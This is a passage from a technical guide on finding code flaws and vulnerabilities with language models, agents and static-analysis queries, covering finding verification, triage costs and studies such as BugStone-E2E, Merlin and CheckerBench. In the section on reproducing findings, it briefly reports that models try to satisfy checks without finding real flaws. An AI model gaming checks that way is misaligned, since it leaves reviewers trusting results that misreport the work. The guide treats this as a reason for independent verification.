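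A progress check can stop a loop long before it reaches the limit. The guide suggests comparing each action and its result with recent ones, which catches exact repeats, or measuring how similar consecutive actions are, which can also catch reworded searches. Neither method catches an agent that keeps opening new files without judging any constructors. For a list, it is better to count new verdicts and step in after, say, 20 steps without one. The program can then tell the agent to try something else, block the repeated action, return to an earlier point, or give the user the partial results.

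*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends naming a run's possible end states in advance and never counting an error as success. For the constructor question, four are enough: complete, stopped at a limit, no progress, and error. The script should assign "complete" only when every constructor has a verdict. An empty table should count as "no violations" only if the run is complete.

The agent should also save each verdict to a file as soon as it makes it. Then, if a run stops after 1,250 constructors, the next session has only the remaining 750 to check, and each step costs less because the session starts with a short history.

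## Checking the findings

The findings from a finished search may still be wrong. A programmer with 200 of them probably can't spend half an hour on each, but she can run the quickest checks first and use the slower ones only on the findings that pass.

### Comparing the finding with the file

A script can open the named file at the right commit and compare it with the finding. For the constructor question, it checks that the quoted call is on or near the stated line, that the named declaration exists, and that its modifiers match the finding. This catches invented files, line references that point to a closing brace, misquoted code, and any `final` the model overlooked on the declaration.

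Findings that quote real code and misunderstand it will pass. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* gives an example from a scan with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Simplified, the code looked like this:

```java
static final String KEY_NAME = "MASTER_KEY";

connection.prepareStatement(
    String.format("select value from settings where name = '%s'", KEY_NAME));
```

The model reported a critical SQL injection because the line inserts text into a database command, a common cause of that flaw. The line exists and does what the finding describes, but the finding is wrong because the inserted text is a constant that no user can change.

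### Confirming the relationship with a parser or analyser

Most findings are claims about how two pieces of code are related, and a conventional program can often check them. For MET05-J, a parser can determine whether the call is inside a constructor. An analyser that resolves names can determine whether the call is on the object under construction, which declaration the call refers to, and whether `setup` leads to `loadDefaults`. For the SQL example, the analyser can trace the inserted text back to the constant and reject the finding.

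This check removes many plausible errors, but it repeats the analyser's mistakes. If the build skipped a directory, the analyser can't confirm a real violation there. The check should therefore mark each finding as confirmed, contradicted or undecided, and only a contradiction justifies discarding one.

A web application can check a user's permissions in many ways, and GitHub's Security Lab found these checks very hard for CodeQL to recognise. The lab therefore used a language model, mostly Claude Sonnet 3.5 (now very old), to look for permission checks in the code CodeQL had flagged and remove false alerts. The model wrote up its evidence but did not try to build an attack, and people verified the results. The lab found exploitable vulnerabilities this way.

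### Asking a second model

A second model can judge what can't be written as a rule. It should start in a new session with the question, the location and the code, but not the first model's verdict or explanation, because a fluent argument for a wrong finding can mislead a model as easily as a person. In October 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI. Its summary of the guide recommends separate steps for finding and confirming vulnerabilities (OpenSSF, 2026). An agent that does both at once often dismisses real ones.

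Contrast Security tested how well models check findings. When Claude judged 523 findings it had produced, it confirmed 1.1% and asked for further analysis of 73%. A panel of Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 confirmed 14.9% and left 57% for further analysis. Security engineers then reviewed the findings that passed the panel and judged half of them false.

The panel in PROBE was much more reliable, probably in part because its models tried to demonstrate each bug, though the code and the findings were also different.

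A second model removes mistakes that it does not share with the first. Suppose 20 of 100 findings are real, and the second model accepts 90% of real findings and 10% of false ones. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, 18 real and 8 false findings remain, so precision is 69%. Now suppose half of the 80 false findings come from a misunderstanding that both models share, such as mistaking a safe function for a dangerous one. The second model accepts all 40 and 4 of the other false findings, so precision is 29%. Adding a third model with the same misunderstanding would leave precision at 29%.

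Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, recommends using one model to find vulnerabilities and a different one to validate them. This should help with mistakes that only one model makes, but it would not have helped with the WordPress plugin described earlier, where models from several companies made the same mistake.

Requiring several models to find the same location independently is a much stricter test. Contrast Security ran three scanners on 50,000 lines of Java and got 59 different findings, but only three appeared in all three scanners' results. The two clearest real flaws were not among those three because the simplest scanner missed both.

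### Reproducing the problem

Running the code provides evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of it. For the `Invoice` class, a test can add a subclass:

```java
class Probe extends Invoice {
    private final Object ready = new Object();

    @Override
    protected void loadDefaults() {
        if (ready == null) {
            throw new AssertionError("called during construction");
        }
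    }
}
```

Creating a `Probe` throws the error because the `Invoice` constructor calls the overriding method before Java initializes `ready`. If `loadDefaults` were `private` or `final`, the test would not compile. A test like this exposes overlooked guards and impossible paths, such as the Vim path that combined code for two operating systems.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a finding is real, because an agent could write a test that calls a faulty function with a value no real caller ever supplies. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, warns that models look for ways to satisfy a check without finding a real flaw. For SQL injection, he has the agent supply two web requests, one that should make the database wait for one second and one for five. A separate program then sends both requests and measures the difference in response time, so the check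 doesn't rely on the agent's account of the result.

A stricter test can also reject real flaws. To check the agent's claim that an attacker can read any file on a server, a tester could require either a request that returns the server's password file or a script that returns any file the tester names. Dolan-Gavitt notes that the first test lets through more false positives and the second misses more real vulnerabilities.

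A test that fails to reproduce a reported flaw is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because the program may not build, or the flaw may need a setting or device that the test machine lacks. Tests that run attacks can do damage. OpenSSF advises running the AI in a sandbox (an isolated environment), with human approval for risky actions and a way to stop it immediately.

### Asking the maintainer

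Maintainers know things the code doesn't record, such as which inputs the program is meant to trust and which behaviour is deliberate. They can therefore spot findings that are reproducible but describe the program working as intended.

Maintainers also make mistakes when they check findings. The maintainer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland says he let through reports that he should have questioned. He now challenges his agent's answers until it produces a detailed explanation of why a report is wrong or, more rarely, an argument that convinces him the report is right. As a result, he accepts fewer false reports but might reject more real ones.

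A team may also reject a correct finding because it doesn't think the code is worth changing. For example, it may decide that a constructor calling an overridable method does no harm in its program and close the report. The location still belongs on the list, because the question was which constructors make such calls.

### BugStone-E2E, step by step

Wu and colleagues combined most of these checks in BugStone-E2E, the system behind the ten Pillow scans. It works in six steps:

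1. **Rules.** Starting with 19,325 serious vulnerabilities published between 2022 and 2026, the system located and verified 2,710 repairs and derived 1,033 rules from them. One rule, based on 13 vulnerabilities in Python projects, covers system commands built from outside text. In PaddleOCR, for example, a file path that the user selected went straight into such a command.
2. **Listing.** A parser finds every call that matches a rule, without using a model.
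3. **Filtering.** Simple fixed checks discard calls that are clearly harmless and keep any they can't decide. Across 15 targets, this cut about 745,000 candidates to 293,000.
4. **Judging.** A model examines the remaining candidates in small groups, each from one file and one rule. It can read callers and guards, and must return evidence with its verdict.
5. **Execution.** An agent builds the program in an isolated environment and tries to trigger each surviving finding. The system restores the environment after every attempt, and it records "could not test" separately from "not exploitable".
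6. **Repair.** For findings with a working demonstration, a model writes a patch. The demonstration must fail with the patch applied and succeed again once the system reverts it. Without the second half, a patch that simply broke the program would pass.

A cheap model can do most of the judging when the tasks are small. On the Pillow candidates, a run with gpt-5-mini cost $161 and a run with GPT-5.5 cost $900, and both reported about the same number of findings. Nobody confirmed these findings by running the code, so the comparison covers only how many each model reported.

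A model can also write new filters from candidates it has already judged. In one test, the model had labelled 814 of 979 candidates as false positives. The new filters removed 261 of these and none of the other 165. Wu and colleagues had required the filters to keep those 165, so the test doesn't show how many real flaws the filters would discard elsewhere.

Wu and colleagues then applied the system to 14 real projects or groups of related projects, including FreeBSD, PyTorch and OpenSSL. These 14 overlap only partly with the 15 targets in the filtering figures.

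| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Candidates after filtering | 173,724 |
| Findings after the model's judgement, without duplicates | 2,933 |
| Findings that reached the execution stage | 2,125 |
| Findings with runtime evidence | 644 |
| Findings with a working demonstration | 224 |
| Findings confirmed as exploitable | 62 |

About 30% of the findings that reached the execution stage had runtime evidence, meaning a crash, a warning from a memory checker, or a signal that the test reached the dangerous operation. The system rejected another 1,099, just over half of those at this stage, as harmless or not exploitable, even though the model had cited code evidence for each. For the remaining 382, it had an argument that the code was reachable but no runtime evidence of a problem.

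The 808 findings that never reached execution are a backlog, and 704 of them come from FreeBSD. FreeBSD also accounts for 459 of the 644 findings with runtime evidence, but only 40 of those 459 had a working demonstration, compared with all 95 of the PyTorch findings with runtime evidence. Anyone quoting a success rate for the system should say which row of the table it comes from.

The repair step passed its test on all 23 findings that Wu and colleagues tried. Two of the three programs were exercises, and the agent wrote down the results itself. The third program, OpenAI's Python library, supplied 11 of the 23 findings. That is hard to reconcile with the project results, which include no runtime evidence for any of the library's 34 findings.

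Blocking one attack is much easier than repairing a flaw. Wheeler's OpenSSF guide, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, cites 1Password's finding that models fully repaired complex vulnerabilities without materially changing the program 26% of the time. A critical review found that some of 1Password's prompts had asked for the wrong fix or had forbidden testing, and that 86% of the patches blocked the supplied attack. Wheeler considers the 86% figure far too generous as a measure of repair. In PatchBench, a test on C and C++ code that also checked whether the program still worked, the best agent solved 59% of 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent. The guide recommends automated tests and human review before merging any patch that a model wrote.

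### Locations that never reached the list

These checks only remove entries from a list, so they can't recover violations the search missed. If a search lists 80% of the violations and each of three checks keeps 95% of the real ones it receives, the final recall is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 69%, compared with 80% if the checks were perfect.

Only five of Pillow's 21 known vulnerabilities reached the model, so even flawless judgement and testing could not have raised recall above 24%. The parser never listed 14 of the others, eight of them because BugStone-E2E had no rule covering their type of weakness. The filters discarded the remaining two, despite being instructed to keep anything doubtful.

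Some encryption methods need a fresh number, called a nonce, for every message, but the wolfSSL library could use the same one again. A list of suspicious calls could not have included this flaw, because it lies in the relationship between successive encryptions and no call is wrong by itself. None of the five systems in Wu and colleagues' comparison reported the flaw.

A confirmed finding can lead to others if someone uses it to start a new search. OpenSSF recommends turning every fixed vulnerability into a regression test (which detects the same fault if it returns), a static analysis rule, or a program that feeds the code varied inputs. If a reviewer finds a violation that one constructor causes by calling a private helper, she can write a rule for such calls and apply it to every constructor.

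### Real flaws at scale in 2026

These tools do find many real vulnerabilities. According to OpenSSF, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, and Google's Chrome team attributed a huge rise in its fixes to reports from AI. OpenSSF also reports that Team Atlanta's automated system found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including PHP and memcached. Developers have fixed nine and confirmed eight more. Fixes are strong evidence because people who know the code decided it needed changing.

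The largest programme with public figures is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began on 7 April 2026 and gives selected organisations access to the company's Mythos model. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by early June. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. By October it had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which names human validation as the bottleneck.

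Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two versions of it:

| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Stated true positive rate | 91.4% | 94.2% |

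The true positive rate presumably covers only findings that somebody has assessed, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the thousands still waiting. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, doubts the rate because Anthropic has withdrawn 419 findings and marked more than 1,650 as duplicates. The duplicates are a weak objection, since a flaw that someone else also reported is still a flaw. The withdrawals matter more. If reviewers had counted all 419 as true among roughly 6,000 assessed findings, correcting them would lower the rate to about 87%.

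Repairs lag far behind findings. In a guide reprinted in TraeAI's *使用大语言模型保障源代码安全*, Anthropic reported that it had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities by 22 May and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. Between September and November, the ledger gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

The ledger probably undercounts repairs. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. But even if the true number of fixes were several times higher, most of the findings would still be unrepaired.

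*Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a faster route that Anthropic began offering in October. It sends model-written reports, without human review, to projects that opt in. VulnCheck counted 34 published reports to curl, a program for transferring data. The curl maintainers decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities and had not yet assessed nine. They had therefore accepted 24% of the 25 reports they had assessed. One project is a small sample, and a rejected report may still describe an ordinary bug, but the gap between 24% and 94% suggests how many reports human review had been filtering out.

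### Many real findings, unknown recall

Mozilla's 423 repairs show that the reports were useful, but not how many security bugs remain in Firefox, because nobody knows the total. A tool that found 423 of 450 bugs would have the same monthly count as one that found 423 of 5,000.

A high true positive rate also doesn't show how many vulnerabilities were missed. A talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) describes a team that reached a 90% rate after documenting which failures mattered in its system. The summary points out that this is the share of reported findings that were real, not the share of all vulnerabilities that were found. In PROBE, most of the sampled findings were valid, but every model missed most of the known bugs.

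Benchmarks of known flaws have a known total, so we can measure the share that a model finds. Anthropic reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Newer models will probably miss fewer locations on other tasks too, but a tool that finds 85% of individual locations will still rarely list all of them when there are many.

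### The cost of triage

News coverage of AI scanners often quotes a comparison from Contrast Security. In the version given by Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, scanning a codebase of two million lines cost about $315 and triage of the findings cost about $128,000. Contrast Security's own account gives 1.8 million lines and shows that nobody spent the second sum. The scan took seven hours and returned 3,560 findings. The company multiplied these by half an hour each and by $72, the hourly cost of a security engineer:

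```
3,560 findings × 0.5 hours × $72 = $128,160
```

Half an hour per finding is a reasonable assumption, since *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* reports that checking took about 25 minutes per warning. Assuming that a team would read all 3,560 findings is less reasonable, because it would normally merge duplicates and start with the roughly 1,000 that the scanner rated as high severity. Checking those would cost about $36,000. The scan was also basic, and the code had already been through years of security testing, so the easy flaws were probably gone.

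Contrast Security sells tools that monitor running applications, and its article ends by recommending that approach, so the company benefits if triage looks expensive. But the calculation is easy to repeat with other numbers, and with most plausible ones, people's time costs far more than the scan.

A more careful scan moves some of the cost from people to computing. Contrast Security estimated that a scan using specialised agents for each type of vulnerability would cost $43,000 to $107,000, or $65,000 to $150,000 including triage. It extrapolated these figures from a partial run, so they are much less certain than the $315.

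Before committing months to a long list of findings, a team can check a random sample. Checking a hundred findings takes about 50 hours and costs $3,600 at the same rate. If five are real, the share of real findings in the whole list is probably between 2% and 11%, and the team may do better to narrow the question and search again.

Many teams are already behind on the findings they have. In StackHawk's *The 2026 State of AI-Era AppSec*, a survey by another security vendor, half the respondents said their teams spend at least 40% of their time on triage and setting priorities. Markovic reports from Contrast Security's monitoring data that the average application has 106 known vulnerabilities in code written in-house, and that its developers fix 3.4 a month. Clearing the list at that rate would take 31 months if scanners found no more.

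Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have even less time to spare, so it matters who does the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft started with thousands of raw findings in six open-source projects and sent the maintainers 99 checked reports.

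## Having the model write a query instead of the answer

Much of the effort in triage goes into checking each finding separately. A language model can instead translate the question into a query, which a static analyser then runs over all the code. The model needs only the question and some documentation about the query language, so the code doesn't have to fit in its context window. The user can save the query and run it again after every commit, and anyone who knows the query language can see exactly what rule it applies. The main risk is that the model translates the question wrongly, which affects the results for every file.

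### From a question to a working query

Nazari and colleagues use a common Java mistake to explain how Merlin writes its CodeQL queries. If `a` and `b` are arrays, `a.equals(b)` checks only whether they are the same array in memory. To compare their contents, the programmer needs `Arrays.equals(a, b)`. The user asks for every call of the first kind and describes the output table, which here has one column for the location of the call. Merlin then works through these steps with GPT-4o:

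1. **Writing a test.** The model writes a small Java class that contains the mistake. In the example, `arr1` is an array of objects, `arr2` and `arr3` are arrays of integers, and three lines call `equals` on `arr1`.
2. **Looking up documentation.** The model picks keywords from the question and suggests CodeQL features that match them. Merlin checks each suggestion against the online documentation. Three of the first five, including a class called `ArrayType`, do not exist, so the model has to try again.
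3. **Compiling.** The model's first query uses `ArrayType` anyway, and CodeQL rejects it. Merlin returns the error message with the relevant documentation, and the model revises the query until it compiles.
4. **Running the test.** The compiled query finds none of the three mistakes. It requires both arrays to have the type `int[]`, but `arr1` contains objects.
5. **Finding the cause.** The model writes a helper query that lists every call to `equals` with the types on both sides, much as a programmer adds print statements to a faulty program. The output leads it to CodeQL's `Array` class, which covers arrays of every type.
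6. **Searching the codebase.** The corrected query finds all three mistakes in the test, so Merlin runs it on the user's code.

A shortened version of the final query looks like this:

```ql
import java

from MethodCall call
where
  call.getMethod().hasName("equals") and
  call.getQualifier().getType() instanceof Array and
  call.getArgument(0).getType() instanceof Array
select call.getLocation()
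```

The test in step 4 is weak because Merlin accepts a query as soon as it returns anything for the test class. A query that listed every call to `equals` would pass, and so would one that found only one of the three mistakes. The same model writes the test and the query, so it can make the same mistake in each. For example, the query above relies on declared types, so it misses an array stored in a variable declared as `Object`. A stricter test would include that case and some harmless comparisons, and require the query to report exactly the right lines.

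### Results on 182 questions

Nazari and colleagues took 142 questions from SpotBugs' checks and 40 from queries published by GitHub Security Lab, and used the output of those checks and queries as the reference set. The 13 codebases had 220 to 5,785 files each.

| Approach | Average precision | Average recall | Pooled precision | Pooled recall | Questions with nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
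| Gemini 3 Pro, asked directly | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 2 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5), asked directly | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, asked for a query | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 175 |
| GPT-4o with documentation | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 142 |
| GPT-4o with documentation and compiler errors | 0.35 | 0.31 | under 0.01 | 0.30 | 92 |
| Merlin | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 32 |

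Merlin had the highest recall by both the average (macro) and the pooled (micro) measure, although it used GPT-4o, which is much older than the competing models. The test class and helper queries doubled its average recall, from 0.31 to 0.62. Newer models also wrote poor queries without such aids. When Nazari and colleagues asked them to write CodeQL queries, average recall was 0.06 for Claude Code and 0.05 for Gemini 3 Pro.

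Merlin still returned no results for 32 questions. The reference set was empty for only 24, so in at least 8 cases Merlin missed everything the reference tool found.

Only about 3 in 100 of the locations Merlin reported matched the reference set. Some of the others were correct, and according to programmers' labels for a sample, Merlin had higher precision and recall than SpotBugs. But gaps in the reference set probably can't explain most of the mismatches. Merlin's pooled recall and precision imply that it reported roughly 20 locations for every one in the reference set (0.64 / 0.03). For half of Merlin's locations to be right, the reference tools would need to have missed about nine-tenths of the real ones. A few very broad queries probably produced most of the excess, since the average precision per question was much higher.

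### A study with 18 programmers

Nazari and colleagues also asked 18 people to find and fix violations of three Java rules, with 40 minutes per rule. The rules were MET05-J, the array comparison rule above, and one that forbids a class from returning references to its private data if other code could change that data. Each participant did at least one task with Merlin and at least one without it. They could use any other tools, including AI assistants.

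With Merlin, participants identified violations 3.8 times as accurately on average and took 31% less time. Accuracy rose 5.6-fold for the constructor rule but 1.6-fold for the array rule, where a text search for `.equals(` worked for most people. On the array task, the differences in time and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance.

Thirteen of the participants were students. Nazari and colleagues also chose rules with fewer than ten violations in the codebase, so the study doesn't show how well people would handle a list of several hundred. The 3.8-fold ratio doesn't show how complete the answers were, since a rise from 10% to 38% and a rise from 25% to 95% would both produce it. A handwritten CodeQL query supplied the correct answers, so the study could not penalise Merlin for missing violations that CodeQL cannot detect.

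None of the participants had used CodeQL before, but a quick look at the generated query made them confident that the search was exhaustive. This is concerning because someone who can't read the language can see that the query applies to the whole database, but may not notice if it tests the wrong condition. Nazari and colleagues themselves warn that users may trust Merlin too much.

### Queries based on known flaws

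Merlin starts with a question in plain English, while several security tools start with a known flaw or type of flaw, which gives the model a real example to test against.

IRIS has the model write only part of the query. Experts write the logic that follows untrusted data through a program, and the model fills in the sources, where such data enters, and the sinks, the sensitive operations it may reach. MoCQ, which Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns*, describe, has the model write the whole query. They combined the two systems on 132 known Java vulnerabilities:

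| Query logic | Sources and sinks | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | CodeQL | 37 (28%) |
| CodeQL | IRIS | 68 (52%) |
| MoCQ | CodeQL | 55 (42%) |
| MoCQ | IRIS | 82 (62%) |

Both parts helped, and knowing the project's sources and sinks helped more than changing the logic. In every combination, more than 80% of the reports were false.

MoCQ also writes queries for Joern, an open-source analyser that represents code as a searchable graph. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, it produced queries that found 269 of 343 known vulnerabilities in four languages, with 197 false positives. Expert-written queries for the same analyser found 222, with 184 false positives. Together, the two sets found 292, because each covered cases the other missed. For example, the experts had overlooked that PHP accepts `eCHo` as well as `echo`, but their queries were better at finding multi-step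 SQL injection attacks.

KNighter uses a language model to turn past repairs to the Linux kernel into checkers for the Clang Static Analyzer. In one repair, a developer added a check after a call to `devm_kzalloc`, a function that returns a null pointer when it can't reserve memory. The model wrote a checker that looks for calls without that check, and the checker found three new bugs. The function's name appears more than 7,000 times in the kernel, so having a model read every use would be expensive, but running the checker takes only ordinary computing time. In *KNighter*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that the checkers had found 92 new bugs and that developers had confirmed 77 of them.

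But a checker derived from one repair can be very narrow. Li and colleagues gave KNighter 74 known C and C++ vulnerabilities to learn from, then tested it on 138 others. It found 57, while MoCQ found 108. KNighter's checkers often depended on the exact names in the original code, so they missed the same mistake under other names. Such a checker can help find more instances of a particular bug, but it can't show that a project has no memory leaks.

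### How well newer models write queries

In *QLCoder* (late 2025), Wang, Li and colleagues gave an agent the public record of a Java vulnerability and asked it to write a CodeQL query that would report the flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. The agent, built on Claude Code, could look up CodeQL's documentation and test its queries on both versions. Of its queries for 176 vulnerabilities, 99.4% compiled, but only 53.4% reported the flaw in the vulnerable version alone. Claude Code without the added tools succeeded on 10%.

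*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, run in autumn 2026, of seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model worked in three agent programs on 300 tasks, writing CodeQL queries for Java, Python, JavaScript and Go, and Clang checkers for C and C++. The agent had 50 minutes and received the repair, the code before and after it, documentation and example checkers. To pass, a query or checker had to distinguish the vulnerable version from the repaired one, produce few false positives on the rest of the project, and be graded by a model as describing the flaw properly.

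On average, 78% of the results compiled and 74% distinguished the two versions, but only 32% passed every test. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in an agent program called OpenCode, passed 45%. The grading is strict partly because it covers how the agent worked as well as what it produced. When He and colleagues ignored the working process and whether the run ended normally, the pass rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 40% to 49%. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since.

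The best model for each language passed an average of 65% of the Python tasks and 54% of the Java tasks across the three agent programs, but only 25% of the C and C++ tasks. A Clang checker is a C++ program that has to track the state of memory, so it is probably harder to write than most CodeQL queries.

Only about 1% of the 4,360 failed runs that He and colleagues examined were compilation errors, while a quarter ran out of time and about a fifth described the flaw inadequately. In some cases the agent planned to follow the possible paths through a program but wrote a checker that only matched the code's structure and ignored its locks.

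These models still rely heavily on feedback. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate fell from 40% to 13% when it could not see the results of running its checker, and to 8% without the documentation and examples. In a single reply with no tools, it passed 0.3% of the tasks. Conditions differed somewhat between runs, but that probably doesn't explain such large drops. Asking a chatbot for a CodeQL query and pasting it into the analyser is much like the single-reply test.

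A plain-English question usually comes without a known repair to test the query against. *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling* (Melo, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) used feedback from a second model instead. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Joern queries, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the code they flagged and some of the code they didn't. For example, a query that reports any database call containing user input will wrongly flag `execute(sql, (name,))`, where the database treats `name` purely as data. The query should require the input to reach the first argument, which holds the SQL command.

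In eight runs on a benchmark of 1,230 small Python test cases, the model's queries had an average F1 of 0.74. In a pilot on real projects, queries written from code that predated 19 vulnerabilities caught 10 of them. The model wrote a new set of queries in each run, so asking it again may produce a different query and a different list, whereas rerunning a saved query gives the same list.

### When an empty table is wrong

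A faulty query often returns no results. KNighter made 273 failed attempts while developing checkers for 61 kernel repairs. In 207 of them, the checker ran but did not distinguish the buggy code from the repaired code, and 173 of those checkers reported no problem in either version. KNighter caught these mistakes because the first version had a known bug. A user with a new question has no known violation to test the query against unless she plants one.

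Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization*, give an example of how small the fault can be. Their system, LogicLoc, has a model write queries in Datalog, the basis of CodeQL's QL. To test whether some text contains a keyword, the query must give the keyword first:

```
contains("keyword", text)
```

Models often reverse the keyword and the text. The reversed condition is valid, but it checks whether the keyword contains the whole text, so it almost never matches. LogicLoc corrects this mistake automatically.

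For other empty results, LogicLoc relaxes the query slightly to see whether it then returns anything. It may accept names that merely contain the requested text, or remove one condition at a time. If a relaxed version returns something, LogicLoc calls the empty result "fragile" and tells the model which condition it changed. If every version stays empty, it calls the result "stable". LogicLoc uses the relaxed queries only for diagnosis and never returns their results as the answer.

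A fragile result can still be correct. Suppose no constructor in a codebase calls an overridable method. If LogicLoc removes the condition "overridable", the query will return every method call in every constructor. The original empty result was correct, but a model given these new results may loosen the query until it reports something false.

Xu and colleagues tested LogicLoc on 225 questions about nine Python projects. The questions described the code's structure without naming anything in it. One asked for functions with more than 15 parameters, excluding constructors. In Astropy, an astronomy library, two functions matched, with 19 and 17 parameters. LogicLoc returned exactly the right files for 48% of the questions and exactly the right functions for 38%. Four other systems, including LocAgent, never returned exactly the right functions. They were at a disadvantage because they produce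 ranked suggestions, often a fixed number, rather than a complete list.

When Xu and colleagues changed some of the questions so that nothing in the code matched, LogicLoc correctly answered "no match found" for more than 70% of them, while the other systems kept suggesting locations. Even so, this test gives little reason to accept an empty answer without checking it.

The user can check an empty table by counting how many results remain after each condition, which takes a few short helper queries. For the constructor question, the counts might be:

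```
constructors in the database:                       2,000
calls they make on the object under construction:   3,400
calls to methods that a subclass could override:        0
```

If the first count is zero, the database is probably missing code. Here the first two counts look reasonable, so the third condition needs checking. If the project has many ordinary public methods, she can pick one that a constructor calls and work out why the query excludes it.

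### Wrong in the same way every time

A query can find many real locations and still miss a whole group of others. For example, a query for MET05-J that examines only the calls written inside constructors will miss the `Invoice` class, whose constructor violates the rule through a private helper. Rerunning the query will return the same incomplete list.

Official queries have such gaps too. CodeQL's query for double frees looks for C code that releases the same memory twice. It missed cases like this one:

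```c
if (done)
    free(p);
if (failed)
    free(p);
```

If both conditions are true, the program releases `p` twice. The query compared two releases only when they were in the same branch, so it ignored this pair.

*ARQ* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2026) found this gap by having a model write small test programs and running them. A tool built into the compiler detected the double free while the program ran, but CodeQL reported nothing, so the query had to be wrong. The model then revised the query and checked it against all the earlier test programs. *ARQ* repeated this process for 12 official queries. On one large collection of C programs, the versions revised by Gemini 3.5 Flash made 15,406 correct detections, up from 7,009, and precision stayed at about 98%. But revision can also lose real findings. On a second collection, the queries revised by GPT-5.4 made 4,946 correct detections, compared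 with 5,110 for the originals.

CodeQL needs a description of how each library function passes data along, and some gaps arise because a description covers only some of the function's uses. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (2026) gives an example from JavaScript, where `join` combines pieces of text with a separator between them. CodeQL's query for unsafe file paths treats `join` as building text only when the separator is empty. If a program builds a path with `["uploads", name].join("/")`, the rule doesn't apply, and CodeQL may stop tracking the user's input. A model could add the missing case to the query, but only if it first identifies the gap.

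Rewriting the query can't fix every missed vulnerability. MoCQ's queries missed 74 of the 343 vulnerabilities in its main test. Incomplete queries caused 28 of these misses. The other 46 occurred because the analyser failed to identify which function a call would reach or had inaccurate type information. These problems are common in languages such as PHP and JavaScript, where a program can choose a function by name while it runs.

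CodeQL relies on the build, which can be a serious obstacle with old C and C++ code that may need compilers and libraries nobody has kept. LogicLoc avoids the problem for Python by reading the source files directly. An agent can also read code that doesn't build, and may be the only practical choice for such a project.

### Choosing between a query and an agent

A query works well when the question's conditions are visible in the code's structure, such as types, modifiers, calls and inheritance. An agent is more useful when the answer depends on what the code means or on the project's own conventions.

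| Question | Better starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which constructors call overridable methods? | Query | Keywords and inheritance decide the answer |
| Which functions have more than 15 parameters? | Query | The analyser can count them |
| Which code still calls the outdated interface? | Query | The method has a known declaration |
| Which functions return personal information? | Agent, then query | Somebody must first decide which fields are personal |
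| Which memory does the program never release? | Agent, then query | The project may use its own functions to reserve memory |
| Which error messages would confuse a customer? | Agent | No fixed rule defines "confusing" |

The choice also depends on how often the user will ask the question. Writing a good query can take longer than having an agent search the code. In CheckerBench, only 7% of runs produced a passing result within 10 minutes, and 26% did within 30. Claude Code's whole-project searches averaged 13 minutes, so the agent may finish first for a single question about a small project. A query becomes worthwhile when a team wants to check every new commit or search several projects, because rerunning it doesn't require a language model.

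Before writing a new query, the user should look for an existing one that the model can adapt to her definition, such as GitHub's query for overridable calls in constructors. Changing one condition in a tested query leaves less room for error than writing a query from scratch.

For questions that need both methods, the agent can find the names and the query can find every use of them. To find functions that return personal information, the agent reads the classes that describe customers and employees and proposes a list of fields, such as `birthDate` and `homeAddress`. The user corrects the list, which may have only 30 entries. CodeQL then finds every function that returns one of those fields, including functions in files the agent never opened. If the agent overlooked `taxNumber`, the results will omit every function that returns it. However, somebody who knows the data is much more likely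 to notice one missing field in a list of 30 than the missing functions in a table of hundreds.
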